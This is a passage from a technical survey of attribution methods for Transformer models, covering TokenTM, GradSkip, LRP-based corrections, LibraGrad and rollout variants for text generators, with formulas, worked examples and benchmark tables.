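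$$d_j = \frac{\exp\left(\cos(h_j, f(h_j))\right)}{\sum_{k} \exp\left(\cos(h_k, f(h_k))\right)}$$

The complete update for an attention layer with H heads is

$$U_{ij} = I_{ij} + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \left(\frac{\partial p}{\partial \alpha_{ij}^h}\right)^{+} \alpha_{ij}^h\, \frac{\lVert f^h(h_j)\rVert}{\lVert h_j \rVert}\, d_j^h$$

where p is the probability of the class. TokenTM also includes the feed-forward network, which it treats as attention from each token to itself.

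The direction factor is hard to justify. A transformed token that points away from the original may carry the information that [CLS] needs, and the gradient already shows whether its direction helps the class. The factor also accidentally increases the skip connection's share. The values $d_j$ sum to 1, so they average about 0.005 across the 197 tokens of a standard ViT. This shrinks attention to roughly a two-hundredth of its former weight, while the identity matrix stays the same. With patches half as wide, a model would have 785 tokens, and attention would shrink by another factor of four. At such small values, the product over layers is close to a sum.

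An ablation on ImageNet added the components one at a time:

| Version | Overlap with outlines | Highest scores removed first (lower is better) | Lowest scores removed first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One formula applied to the input tokens | 33.42 | 31.95 | 44.92 |
| Plus multiplication across layers | 58.34 | 16.98 | 55.25 |
| Plus length ratio | 59.59 | 16.28 | 55.03 |
| Plus direction | 60.29 | 16.18 | 55.42 |

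Multiplying across layers, which GAE already does, produced more than 90% of the gain on each removal test. The length ratio improved the highest-first test by 0.70 but slightly worsened the other. The direction factor improved them by 0.10 and 0.39, respectively. These two new measurements may therefore help, but only a little.

TokenTM also outperformed GAE on DeiT, a variant of ViT. On ImageNet, it scored 15.75 to GAE's 15.88 when the highest-scored pixels were removed first (lower is better), and 58.12 to 57.53 when the lowest-scored were removed first (higher is better). Its lead in overlap with object outlines was larger, at 64.22 to 61.56.

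In the same experiment, AttCAT's areas were 31.71 and 32.34 for the two opposite orders of removal, so its ranking was barely better than no ranking. This fits the argument that layer normalization makes gradient times input nearly meaningless for the block outputs of a ViT.

### Following only the skip path

Methods that combine gradient-weighted maps from several layers count some effects more than once, because each layer's gradient already includes every path from that layer to the classifier. *Attention Guided CAM* (Leem and Seo, 2024) avoids this by following the gradient only along the skip connection at every later attention step. In the path expansion, this replaces $I + J$ with $I$ at those steps. The gradient still passes through the feed-forward networks.

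Let $\beta^k$ be the restricted gradient of the logit with respect to the features of [CLS] just after the attention step in block k. Moving from block k + 1 back to block k takes only one factor, the derivative of block k's feed-forward step with its skip connection:

$$\beta^{k} = \beta^{k+1} \cdot \frac{\partial\, (\text{features of [CLS] after block } k)}{\partial\, (\text{features of [CLS] after attention in block } k)}$$

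The method uses $\beta^k$ to compute the gradient of each attention weight in the [CLS] row, keeps the positive part, multiplies it by a version of the attention score, and sums the results over all heads and layers.

In the two-layer example, with the real attention weights and the signs kept, the first layer gives 0.2 to [CLS], 0.5 to "good" and −0.6 to "dull". The second layer gives the same positions 0.22, 0.10 and −0.48. The six scores sum to −0.06, and adding the 1 that [CLS] carries through both skip connections gives the logit of 0.94. The method counts no route twice, and it doesn't have to assign a share to the skip connection because it adds the layers' scores. Its weakness is that the second layer credits positions rather than words.

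Leem and Seo's actual method differs from this calculation by discarding negative gradients and replacing the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each match score separately into a number between 0 and 1. They chose the sigmoid because softmax produces isolated peaks, often on a uniform background. But the model itself never uses the sigmoid values. Match scores of 0 and 1 give the same attention weights as scores of 5 and 6 (0.27 and 0.73), whereas the sigmoid gives 0.50 and 0.73 for the first pair and 0.99 and nearly 1 for the second. Two models that compute exactly the same thing could therefore have different maps.

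On ImageNet, boxes and masks derived from the maps overlapped with the marked objects by 0.521, compared with 0.360 for rollout and 0.203 for Transformer Attribution. Recall was much higher than for Transformer Attribution (0.628 compared with 0.218) but precision was lower (0.830 compared with 0.911), so the maps mainly covered more of each object. In a pixel-removal test, the area between the curves for removing the lowest-scored pixels first and the highest-scored pixels first was 0.369, compared with 0.340 for Transformer Attribution and 0.269 for rollout.

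The paper doesn't ablate the skip path, and the sigmoid changed at the same time as the skip rule. The sigmoid spreads the scores more evenly, which by itself would raise recall when a fixed threshold turns the map into a mask, so the improvement in overlap can't be traced to the skip rule. The paper also doesn't compare with GAE.

### GradSkip's gate

GradSkip, the method of Buratti and colleagues, moves relevance backward through a ViT and uses a gate β to divide it at each block:

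$$R^{l-1} = \beta^l\, (\tilde W^l)^{\top} R^l + (1 - \beta^l)\, R^l$$

The first term sends relevance to the patches that received attention, and the second leaves it where it is. $\tilde W^l$ combines the weighted attention heads with the length of each patch's features, and its rows sum to 1. The gate compares the features $O^l$ that leave the block with the features $O^{l-1}$ that enter it, both weighted by the gradient at the block's output:

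$$\beta^l = \frac{\sum \left|\nabla O^l \odot O^l\right|}{\sum \left( \left|\nabla O^l \odot O^l\right| + \left|\nabla O^l \odot O^{l-1}\right| \right)}$$

The sums run over all patches and components. Buratti and colleagues call the numerator the main path and the other term the skip path. They say a block that mostly copies its input will contribute little, because most of the relevance will pass through the skip connection.

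The formula doesn't separate attention's contribution from the skip connection's, because $O^l$ is the output of the block and already contains the input that came through the skip connection. If a block adds nothing, $O^l$ equals $O^{l-1}$ and the gate is exactly one half. At [CLS] in the one-layer example, the gate would be 1.1/(1.1 + 1), or 52%, although attention supplied only 9% of the logit. Replacing $O^l$ with the update $O^l - O^{l-1}$ would give 9%. The published gate stays near the fixed one half that rollout uses whenever the update is small compared with the input.

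Some of the gradient weighting also cancels out. $W^l$ multiplies each row by the size of that patch's gradient, but rescaling the row to sum to 1 removes this factor. An earlier step that balances the gradients between layers has no effect on the final map, because every later formula divides by a sum or compares values from the same layer.

GradSkip has a further problem with ViTs that classify from [CLS]. It discards [CLS] and starts from the patches' gradients after the last block, which are zero in such a model, so the starting relevance would be 0/0. Buratti and colleagues acknowledge that discarding [CLS] may lose useful information, but their formulas don't show how they obtain a starting value. They plan to release the code after publication.

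The reported results are still strong. The first two columns of the table come from testing a base-size ViT on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with removed pixels replaced by the average color. The violation test counts how often a region's score contradicts its actual effect. The "Overlap" column is for SegFormer, a Transformer that labels every pixel of a scene and has no [CLS] token. The "Cost" column gives the number of operations, in billions, needed to produce one ViT map. MUTEX and TIS run the model on many altered inputs, Finer-CAM extends Grad-CAM, and AttnLRP adapts LRP to attention.

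| Method | Insertion minus deletion (higher is better) | Violation test (lower is better) | Overlap, SegFormer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSkip | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.371 | 69 |
| MUTEX | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.241 | 1,003 |
| TIS | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.083 | 17,809 |
| Finer-CAM | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.104 | 85 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.147 | 378 |
| AttnLRP | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.163 | 67 |

GradSkip is slightly more faithful than MUTEX, scores much higher on overlap, and needs about a fourteenth of the computation. The comparison doesn't include GAE.

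The ablations vary only the weighting of the attention heads, so none of this is evidence for the gate. Keeping the heads with weak gradients lowered the faithfulness score from 0.45 to 0.37, and other settings lowered it to as low as 0.32. The head weighting could therefore account for the whole lead over MUTEX. Running GradSkip with β fixed at one half would be an easy way to test whether the gate contributes.

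### The same addition under each rule

The table compares the share of credit that attention receives at the [CLS] position in the one-layer example, first with the original value of "dull" and then with a value of −3, where attention lowers the logit.

| Rule | "Dull" at −2 | "Dull" at −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional LRP split | 9% | −25% |
| The same with Transformer Attribution's normalization | 9% | 17% |
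| Fixed half | 50% | 50% |
| Added identity (GAE) | 41% | 41% |
| Weighted relevance accumulation | 8% | 0% |
| TokenTM | 4% | 5% |
| GradSkip | 52% | 44% |

The first row is correct in both cases because the logit is a plain sum. The other rules return only nonnegative shares, so they can't show that attention as a whole lowered the logit. GAE's share stays the same because GAE had already set the contribution of "dull" to zero.

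A computed share does better than a fixed half in tests on BERT and visual question answering that change only the skip rule. No similar test compares a computed share with adding the identity matrix, even though GAE uses that rule and is the most important method for a newer one to beat.

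## When do the gradients themselves mislead, and can they be corrected?

Most of the methods so far, from GAE to AttCAT, multiply something by a gradient, so they share its weaknesses. A gradient correctly describes the effect of a very small change, but it can give a very inaccurate estimate of the effect of removing a token altogether. Some parts of a Transformer make this error much larger.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

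Suppose the logit in the one-layer example with "good" and "dull" were 11 instead of 1.1. The probability of the positive class would be 0.99998, where the logistic curve is almost flat. Gradient times input, applied to this probability, would give "good" a score of only 0.00008. Yet the probability would fall to 0.5 if all features were zero. This problem is called saturation, because the features have already had their effect and changing them slightly barely changes the probability.

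Integrated gradients avoid it. For an input x and a reference x′, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, give the formula as

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(x' + t\,(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

With zero as the reference, the example's scores are 0.545 for [CLS], 0.227 for "good" and −0.273 for "dull". Apart from rounding, they add up to the rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.99998.

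Explaining the logit instead of the probability also avoids this saturation, without extra computation. But a Transformer can saturate internally too. When one attention weight is close to 1, small changes in the match scores barely affect it, even though a large change could shift the attention to another token.

Integrated gradients require choosing a reference input and running many backward passes, often 50. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) leaves them out of its comparison, partly because users who don't know the correct scores have no criterion for choosing the reference.

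### A product counts twice

The function $x \cdot x$ shows a different error. At $x = 3$ the output is 9 and the derivative is 6, so gradient times input gives 18, twice the output, because each factor receives credit for the whole product. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) prove in *LibraGrad* that this doubling occurs for any product of two functions if each function's scores, including those of its bias terms, add up to its output.

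Attention multiplies values by weights that depend on products of queries and keys. For example, suppose a token with feature 1 attends to itself and to a second token with feature −1, and each feature serves as its token's query, key and value. The match scores are 1 and −1, the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 0.76. If the gradient passes through the attention weights, gradient times input gives the first token 1.51 and the second 0.09, for a total of 1.60, which is more than twice the output.

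Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived the size of this error for an attention head. (This is a different team from the one behind FocusViT.) In the notation used here, and with simplifying assumptions about the averages, the total score of the head's inputs is

$$\sum_i R(h_i) = \sum_j R(o_j) + 2 \sum_j \text{Cov}_j(s, v) \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial o_j}$$

where s stands for the match scores and v for the values, and the covariance uses the attention weights of token j as probabilities. The extra term is large when the values of strongly matching tokens differ from those of the rest. In the example, the covariance is 0.42, which accounts for the surplus of 0.84. Saturation removes the surplus. If the features were 3 and −3, the first token would receive practically all the attention, and the total would match the output.

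### Normalization makes the total vanish

Layer normalization causes the opposite error. Because it ignores the size of its input, a vector's gradient-times-input scores add up to almost nothing, the problem that Brocki and colleagues ran into with CDAM. Ali and colleagues give the exact relation, where ε is the small constant that prevents division by zero:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon} \sum_i R(\text{LN}(x)_i)$$

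With a variance of 1 and a typical ε of $10^{-6}$, about a millionth of the total survives.

For example, the vector (3, 2, 1) becomes (1.22, 0, −1.22). The derivatives of the first output with respect to the three components are 0.20, −0.41 and 0.20. Multiplying them by the components gives 0.61, −0.82 and 0.20, which add up to zero except for rounding, although the output is 1.22. These products cancel only when they are summed, but a token's score is usually this sum.

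In a complete model, the effects of products and normalizations mix, and the scores' total may have little to do with the output. For a Transformer that recognizes digits from a graph of image regions, Ali and colleagues found that these totals almost moved in the opposite direction to the logits.

Integrated gradients don't reliably help here. On the straight path from zero to (3, 2, 1), the normalized vector reaches 99.8% of its final value in the first fiftieth of the path and then hardly changes. Averaging the gradients over 50 evenly spaced steps, starting at the end of the first one, therefore gives a total of 0.005 instead of 1.22. Mehri and colleagues prove that any fixed number of steps fails in this way as ε approaches zero. Their proof covers a single normalization with a zero reference. In a real ViT, a black image doesn't produce zero features, because the model adds a position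 vector to each patch, so the failure may be less complete. Across seven vision models, the total of the integrated gradients still differed from the logit by 6.2 on average, compared with 8.3 for gradient times input.

### What follows for ViT, and why BERT differs

In a pre-norm ViT that classifies from [CLS], a patch can influence the logit in the last block only through that block's first normalization. Its skip connection leads to its own final features, which the classifier doesn't read. If $n_i = \text{LN}(h_i)$ are the normalized features of patch i, the chain rule gives

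$$\sum_k h_{i,k}\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{i,k}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma_i^2 + \varepsilon} \sum_k (n_{i,k} - \beta_k)\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial n_{i,k}}$$

The sum on the right equals CDAM's score except for the learned shift β. Multiplying the sum by the factor in front brings it close to zero, regardless of what the patch contributes.

The effect is less extreme in earlier blocks. A patch's features also travel along the skip connection and mix with later updates, so enlarging them changes their weight relative to those updates. The score isn't zero, but it measures this change in relative weight rather than the patch's contribution.

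The result doesn't carry over directly to BERT, which normalizes after each addition. A word's normalized features go straight into the next block's keys and values, so doubling them doubles the value and changes the match score, and no normalization undoes this for the word alone. The next relevant normalization acts on [CLS], after the model adds the old features of [CLS] to the attention output. If the attention weights stay fixed and there are no biases, doubling all tokens' features doubles this sum, and the normalization cancels the effect. Individual words can therefore have substantial scores at the last block's input, but under these conditions the scores of all tokens, including [CLS], add up to nearly zero.

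Single tokens do lose their scores at one place in BERT, the sum of each token's word, position and segment vectors. BERT normalizes this sum before the first block, so gradient times input applied to it is close to zero for every token. The features after this normalization are a better choice.

### Three ways to correct the backward pass

All three corrections leave the prediction unchanged and alter only how they propagate credit backward. Each treats σ in normalization as a constant, but they handle products differently.

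| Operation | Conservative propagation | AttnLRP | LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight times value | all credit to the value | half each | all credit to the value |
| Softmax and query times key | no credit | credit passes, half each to query and key | no credit |
| Normalization | σ constant | σ constant | σ constant |
| Smooth activation such as GELU | ordinary gradient | all credit to the input | gate constant |
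| Product of two feed-forward branches | ordinary gradient | half each | half each |

Ali and colleagues' method, conservative propagation, treats the attention weights and the standard deviation σ used in normalization as constants. This makes attention and normalization linear, so gradient times input preserves total relevance through these steps. The method takes only a few changes to a model's code, which stop the software from computing gradients for these quantities.

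Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that this ignores how tokens influence the attention weights. Their method gives half of each product's relevance to the attention weight and half to the value. It then passes the attention weights' share back through the softmax to the match scores $s_j$:

$$R_{s_j} = s_j \left( R_{\alpha_j} - \alpha_j \sum_m R_{\alpha_m} \right)$$

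This rule doesn't preserve total relevance. Achtibat and colleagues argue that it shouldn't, because a softmax spreads attention evenly even when all match scores are zero. They treat this default like a bias term that absorbs part of the relevance.

LibraGrad adds rules for the feed-forward network. GELU multiplies its input by a gate between 0 and 1, and LibraGrad holds the gate constant, which has the same effect as AttnLRP's rule. Some newer models multiply two feed-forward branches together, and LibraGrad halves the gradient of each branch. With all these changes, gradient times input plus the contributions of the bias terms equals the logit. Mehri and colleagues confirmed this on 100 images for each of seven models, with an average error of 0.0.

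The example with features 1 and −1 shows how the rules differ:

| Method | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient times input | 1.51 | 0.09 | 1.60 |
| Conservative propagation and LibraGrad | 0.88 | −0.12 | 0.76 |
| AttnLRP | 0.60 | −0.01 | 0.59 |

Only the middle row adds up to the output. AttnLRP's missing 0.17 is the part that the softmax's bias term absorbed.

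Scores can add up to the correct total no matter how credit is split between the factors of a product. LibraGrad's scores would be equally complete if one feed-forward branch received three quarters of the credit and the other one quarter. An equal split also depends on how a programmer groups the multiplications, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The factors receive 6, 6 and 12 if the product is computed as (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it is computed as 2 × (3 × 4). With either grouping, setting any one factor to zero reduces the product from 24 to 0.

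You et al. then built two image classifiers with attention but no softmax, which compute the same function but do the multiplications in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79. Standard attention can't be reordered this way because it has a softmax between the two products, but the example shows that scores from the half-and-half rule depend partly on how the function is coded, not only on the function itself.

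### Tests of conservative propagation and AttnLRP

Ali and colleagues tested their two changes separately. In one test, they started from a text of unknown-word markers and restored the original words, highest score first. The table gives the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. In the other test, they replaced words, smallest absolute score first, and measured the squared change in the logits.

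| Method | Restoring, SST-2 (higher is better) | Restoring, IMDB (higher is better) | Replacing, SST-2 (lower is better) | Replacing, IMDB (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAE | 0.821 | 0.872 | 2.26 | 1.63 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 2.10 | 0.87 |
| Attention weights constant | 0.855 | 0.911 | 2.02 | 0.77 |
| σ constant | 0.907 | 0.935 | 1.78 | 0.69 |
| Both constant | 0.908 | 0.939 | 1.56 | 0.65 |

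Correcting the normalization brought most of the gain. Holding the attention weights constant made little difference in the restoring test, and on its own it slightly lowered the result on IMDB. In the replacing test, it helped on both datasets. Combining the two corrections gave the best restoring score on all nine datasets, which also included tweets, dialogues, digits and molecules.

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with conservative propagation on a base-size ViT and on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They scored each method by the area between two curves, one from removing the least relevant tokens first and the other from removing the most relevant first, so higher is better.

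| Method | ViT, ImageNet | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| GAE | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Conservative propagation | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Conservative propagation with γ-rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

The γ-rule is an older LRP technique that reduces noise by giving extra weight to positive contributions in linear layers. AttnLRP uses it for ViT but not for Llama. On ViT, the γ-rule accounts for nearly all of AttnLRP's advantage over conservative propagation. Adding it to conservative propagation raised the score from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP's attention rule added only 0.13. On Llama 2, where neither method used the γ-rule, AttnLRP's lead was much larger. That lead may come partly from Llama's feed-forward network, which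 multiplies two branches, so the Llama result doesn't isolate the effect of the attention rule either.

### The LibraGrad results

LibraGrad corrects the gradient that other methods use, so Mehri and colleagues could run each method with and without it. Their preferred combination is FullGrad+, which adds up gradient times features over all layers and includes the bias terms:

$$R_i = \sum_{l} h_i^{l} \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_i^{l}} + \sum_{b} b \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial b_i}$$

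Here $\partial y / \partial b_i$ is the gradient with respect to the bias $b$ as used at position $i$. Dropping the bias terms gives a formula close to AttCAT without its attention factor.

The main test removes the highest-scored patches first and tracks how often the model still gives its original answer. The score is 100 minus the area under this curve, so higher is better. Where a model allowed it, Mehri and colleagues left patches out of the input entirely instead of painting them black. The ViT-B columns average results over four datasets of 1,000 images each: ImageNet, a harder collection of ImageNet variants, X-rays and photographs of pets. The other columns average results over seven larger or newer models on ImageNet.

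| Method | ViT-B | ViT-B, corrected | Other models | Other models, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 37.0 | 38.1 | 30.7 | 45.1 |
| AttCAT | 49.4 | 61.8 | 43.4 | 63.5 |
| GAE | 53.4 | 55.2 | 48.7 | 51.5 |
| TokenTM | 52.0 | 53.1 | 49.8 | 51.7 |
| FullGrad+ | 48.1 | 62.8 | 40.6 | 64.2 |

A random order scored 26.9 on ViT-B and 25.4 on the other models. GAE and TokenTM don't apply to SigLIP, one of the seven models, because it has no [CLS] token. Without SigLIP, FullGrad+ has a corrected average of 62.6, still 11 points above GAE.

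The correction helped AttCAT and FullGrad+ the most, which fits the theory because both multiply gradients by features that the next block normalizes, whereas GAE and TokenTM use the gradients of attention weights. Even before the correction, AttCAT did much better than random, so the near-zero scores in the last block don't ruin the sum over all blocks. However, Wu and colleagues found its ranking on DeiT barely better than random, and this discrepancy remains unexplained.

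Integrated gradients were a poor substitute for LibraGrad. On ViT-L, averaging over 50 steps raised the score of gradient times input from 33.9 to 35.9, but lowered AttCAT's from 44.8 to 43.2 and GAE's from 51.8 to 43.6. LibraGrad raised the three scores to 40.5, 61.3 and 55.4 with a single backward pass.

An ablation on EVA2-S, a vision model whose feed-forward network multiplies two branches, shows which rules matter for FullGrad+:

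| Version | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| All corrections | 71.7 |
| Without the activation rule | 71.6 |
| Without the bias terms | 71.5 |
| Without the rule for two branches | 67.0 |
| Without the attention rule | 65.2 |
| Without the attention and normalization rules | 61.2 |
| Without the normalization rule | 49.9 |
| No corrections | 48.0 |

Normalization again matters most. Correcting only attention was worse than correcting neither attention nor normalization (49.9 compared with 61.2), possibly because the two errors partly offset each other.

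Mehri and colleagues' tables contain exceptions to the improvement they describe as universal. On the X-rays, gradient times input fell from 25.5 to 21.6. In a test of how well the maps match object outlines, TokenTM fell from 56.0 to 54.2 on BEiT2-L, and a version of Grad-CAM that adds up all layers fell from 60.3 to 46.7 on DeiT3-H.

The comparison with the LRP methods is also hard to interpret. On ViT-B, conservative propagation differs from corrected gradient times input only in minor ways, such as the activation rule, yet it scored 33.9 and the corrected method 38.1, a gap that probably comes from the implementations. AttnLRP scored 40.6, well below GAE, whereas Achtibat and colleagues had found it far ahead of GAE on a ViT. Different settings of the γ-rule could explain this, since they call adjusting the rule crucial for vision models.

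### Does a corrected gradient make attention unnecessary?

Mehri and colleagues conclude that Transformers may not need their own attribution methods, because FullGrad+ works for any network and beats most specialized methods once the gradient is corrected. FullGrad+ differs from AttCAT mainly in using bias terms instead of an attention factor. The bias terms hardly matter in the ablation, so comparing the two methods mainly tests the effect of attention. Before the correction, AttCAT led by 1.3 points on ViT-B and 2.8 on the other models. Afterward, FullGrad+ led narrowly, by 1.0 and 0.7 points respectively. Attention thus seems to have compensated for poor gradients, and it adds little when the gradients are better.

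AttCAT is still a reasonable choice. With the correction, it scored slightly higher than FullGrad+ for ViT-B on ImageNet itself (63.5 to 63.1) and clearly higher for SigLIP (77.4 to 73.5). Someone who already uses AttCAT would gain far more from correcting the gradient than from switching methods.

In the comparison with object outlines on 5,000 images, corrected FullGrad+ had the best average score, 67.9, but corrected GAE did better on three of the six models where GAE applies. On DeiT3-H, for example, GAE scored 76.5 and FullGrad+ scored 65.1.

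Completeness doesn't explain why FullGrad+ performs best. Corrected gradient times input at the input layer adds up exactly to the logit, apart from biases, but it scored 38.1 on ViT-B, below raw attention at 43.1. FullGrad+ scored 62.8, although it sums over all layers and so counts the output many times. Correcting the gradient clearly helps, but most of the remaining advantage comes from combining layers, and the theory doesn't explain why that helps.

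Later studies have tested parts of this work more than the whole. The 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues covers 13 methods, including integrated gradients and AttnLRP but not LibraGrad, on eight vision models. AttnLRP was applicable to only one of the seven Transformer models because the others lack the kind of attention matrix it requires.

### What constant factors hide

Holding σ constant makes the scores add up, but ignores the inputs' effect on σ. Suppose the vector (3, 2, 1) is the sum of (2, 1, 1) from the skip connection and (1, 1, 0) from attention. The table explains the first component after normalization, 1.22.

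| Part | Ordinary gradient | σ constant | Fall in output if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip connection | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Attention | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.19 |
| Total | 0 | 1.22 | |

With σ held constant, attention appears to supply a third of the output. Yet removing attention would raise the output to 1.41, because attention also increases σ, which shrinks everything else. The ordinary gradient correctly reflects this, but its scores always sum to zero, so the skip connection and attention get equal and opposite scores whatever their sizes. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) also treat σ as constant, and they say their method measures contributions to the computation that took place, not the effects of an intervention. They developed it for pre-norm models and note that BERT's arrangement would need a different treatment.

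A score computed with attention weights held constant leaves out how one token changes the attention to another. In the example with features 1 and −1, the second token's score of −0.12 is correct if the weights stay fixed. But deleting the token shifts the attention it received to the first token, which raises the output by 0.24, twice the magnitude of the score.

In a task from research on GPT-2, the model should complete "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". The second "Bob" triggers attention heads that change the queries of later heads, so that these copy "Alice" instead of "Bob". Chen and colleagues measured the share of all positive credit for predicting "Bob" that went to the second "Bob". It was 26.2% with constant attention weights and 2.1% with AttnLRP. In similar texts without a repeated name, a name in that position received 73.9% and 54.5%, respectively,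 of the credit for predicting itself. Both methods detect that the second "Bob" suppresses the prediction of "Bob", but the one with constant weights ignores queries and misses more of the effect. Chen and colleagues caution that the task has no known correct scores.

Tests on ordinary text don't consistently favor either rule. You and colleagues compared the scores on BERT with the effect of masking one token at a time:

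| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Deletion, SST | Deletion, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Conservative propagation | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

The deletion columns give the area between the curves for removing the lowest-scored tokens first and the highest-scored tokens first, so higher is better. Treating attention weights as constant made the scores agree much better with single-token masking on SST, but not noticeably better on IMDB. When You and colleagues switched AttnLRP to constant weights one layer at a time, the middle and later layers benefited most. They suspect that the softmax rule fails where match scores are large but similar, because the local gradient is then a poor guide to the effect of removing a token.

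Chen and colleagues found the opposite order on GPT-2 small, where AttnLRP scored 0.066 in a deletion test with 300 sentences and the version with constant attention weights scored 0.049. Agreement with single-token masking is also an imperfect standard. On IMDB, ranking words by their actual masking effects scored only 3.14 in the deletion test, less than half the score of either LRP method, because the effect of removing several words together can differ greatly from the sum of their separate effects.

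## Do these methods work on models that generate text?

Most of the tests so far used classifiers such as BERT and ViT, which make a single prediction from [CLS]. A text generator such as Llama predicts one token, adds it to its input and repeats. A 200-token answer therefore comes from 200 predictions, each with its own importance scores. To explain a whole phrase, a user can add up the log-probabilities of its tokens and attribute the sum to the input tokens.

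The tokens a model has already written also carry information from the prompt. Suppose a question contains the numbers 12 and 3, and the model writes "12 × 3 = 36, so the total is 36". The model can copy the second 36 from the first, and a direct attribution then assigns importance to the model's own output rather than to the question. Gradients recover only part of the missing influence. They pass through the features at the position of the first 36, but not through the choice of 36 as the next token, because choosing a token is a discrete step.

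The size of the attention matrices is also a practical problem for long contexts. In an 80-layer model with a context of 128,000 tokens, they have about 650 billion nonzero entries, even after averaging over heads.

The causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones, is a serious problem for rollout but no obstacle to a method such as AttnLRP, which did well on Llama 2.

### Why rollout favors early tokens

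Suppose each of three tokens attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. The attention matrix A and the matrix that rollout makes from it by mixing in half of the identity are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac34 & 0 \\ \tfrac16 & \tfrac16 & \tfrac23 \end{pmatrix}$$

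The model predicts the next token from the last position, so the token scores are the last row of the product over layers. The table shows how these scores change with depth, and how they differ when attention's share is one tenth instead of one half.

| Attention's share | Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
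| 1/2 | 6 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 1/2 | 12 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1/10 | 12 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

The first token can attend only to itself, so its position receives no information from the others. The other positions receive some of the first token's information at every layer, so the first token's share keeps growing. After 12 layers, rollout assigns it 94% of the importance, even though no token gave it extra attention weight.

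The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that attention supplies half of every update is wrong. If attention supplies one tenth, the scores form a U shape, with the first and last tokens scoring higher than the middle one.

Herasimchyk and colleagues found that real models are much closer to this last row. They replaced the fixed half with a share λ for each layer, which they computed from the size of the features before the attention step ($H_{l-1}$), the size of what attention adds, and the size of the sum ($H_l$):

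$$\lambda_l = \frac{\lVert H_l \rVert + \lVert \text{Attn}_l \rVert - \lVert H_{l-1} \rVert}{2\, \lVert H_l \rVert}$$

At the [CLS] position in the one-layer "good" and "dull" example, this gives (1.1 + 0.1 − 1)/2.2, or 9%, which is attention's true share of the logit.

They then compared rollout with the measured influence of each position. They measured influence as the length of the gradient of the predicted token's probability with respect to each input embedding. The ten models had between 3 and 176 billion parameters and included BLOOM, Falcon and Qwen2.5. In the main test, they averaged the influence over 1,000 web texts of 256 tokens each. The error is the average distance influence would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one, as a fraction of the text's length. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the error was 0.62 for attention without skip connections,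 0.60 with the fixed half and 0.09 with the computed shares.

So early tokens have more influence than those in the middle, but far less than ordinary rollout suggests. The comparison uses profiles averaged over many texts, so it doesn't establish that the corrected rollout finds the important words in any particular text.

### RIFT: one route instead of all of them

In a deep model, early tokens also have far more routes to the last position than later ones. With 28 layers, there are 28 routes from the token just before the last one and about $3 \times 10^{27}$ from a token 100 positions back. Rollout adds up all of these routes. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) scores each token by its single best route instead.

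They treat the model as an electrical network. A link from token j to token i in layer l has the same weight as in rollout, $\hat A^l_{ij}$, and its resistance is 1 divided by that weight. The score of token s is

$$\text{RIFT}(s) = \left( \min_{P} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{1}{\hat A^l_{j_l\, j_{l-1}}} \right)^{-1}$$

where a route P moves through positions $j_0 = s, j_1, \dots, j_L$ and ends at the last token. A single weak link makes a route expensive. In the three-token example with 12 layers, the best route from the first token stays in place for 11 layers at a cost of 1 each and then jumps to the last position at a cost of 6, for a total of 17. The three scores are 0.059, 0.048 and 0.056, so the first token no longer dominates.

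Jin and colleagues tested the scores on three Qwen3 models and Llama 3.2, all with at most 4 billion parameters. Their 576 prompts asked either for a fact from a list or, in the SQuAD questions, for a word from a Wikipedia paragraph. In each prompt, they replaced 12 tokens, one at a time, with random tokens of the same kind and measured how much the support for the answer changed. They did this twice for each token. The table gives the average rank correlation between the scores and the size of this change. The second column shows how well the results of the two replacements agreed.

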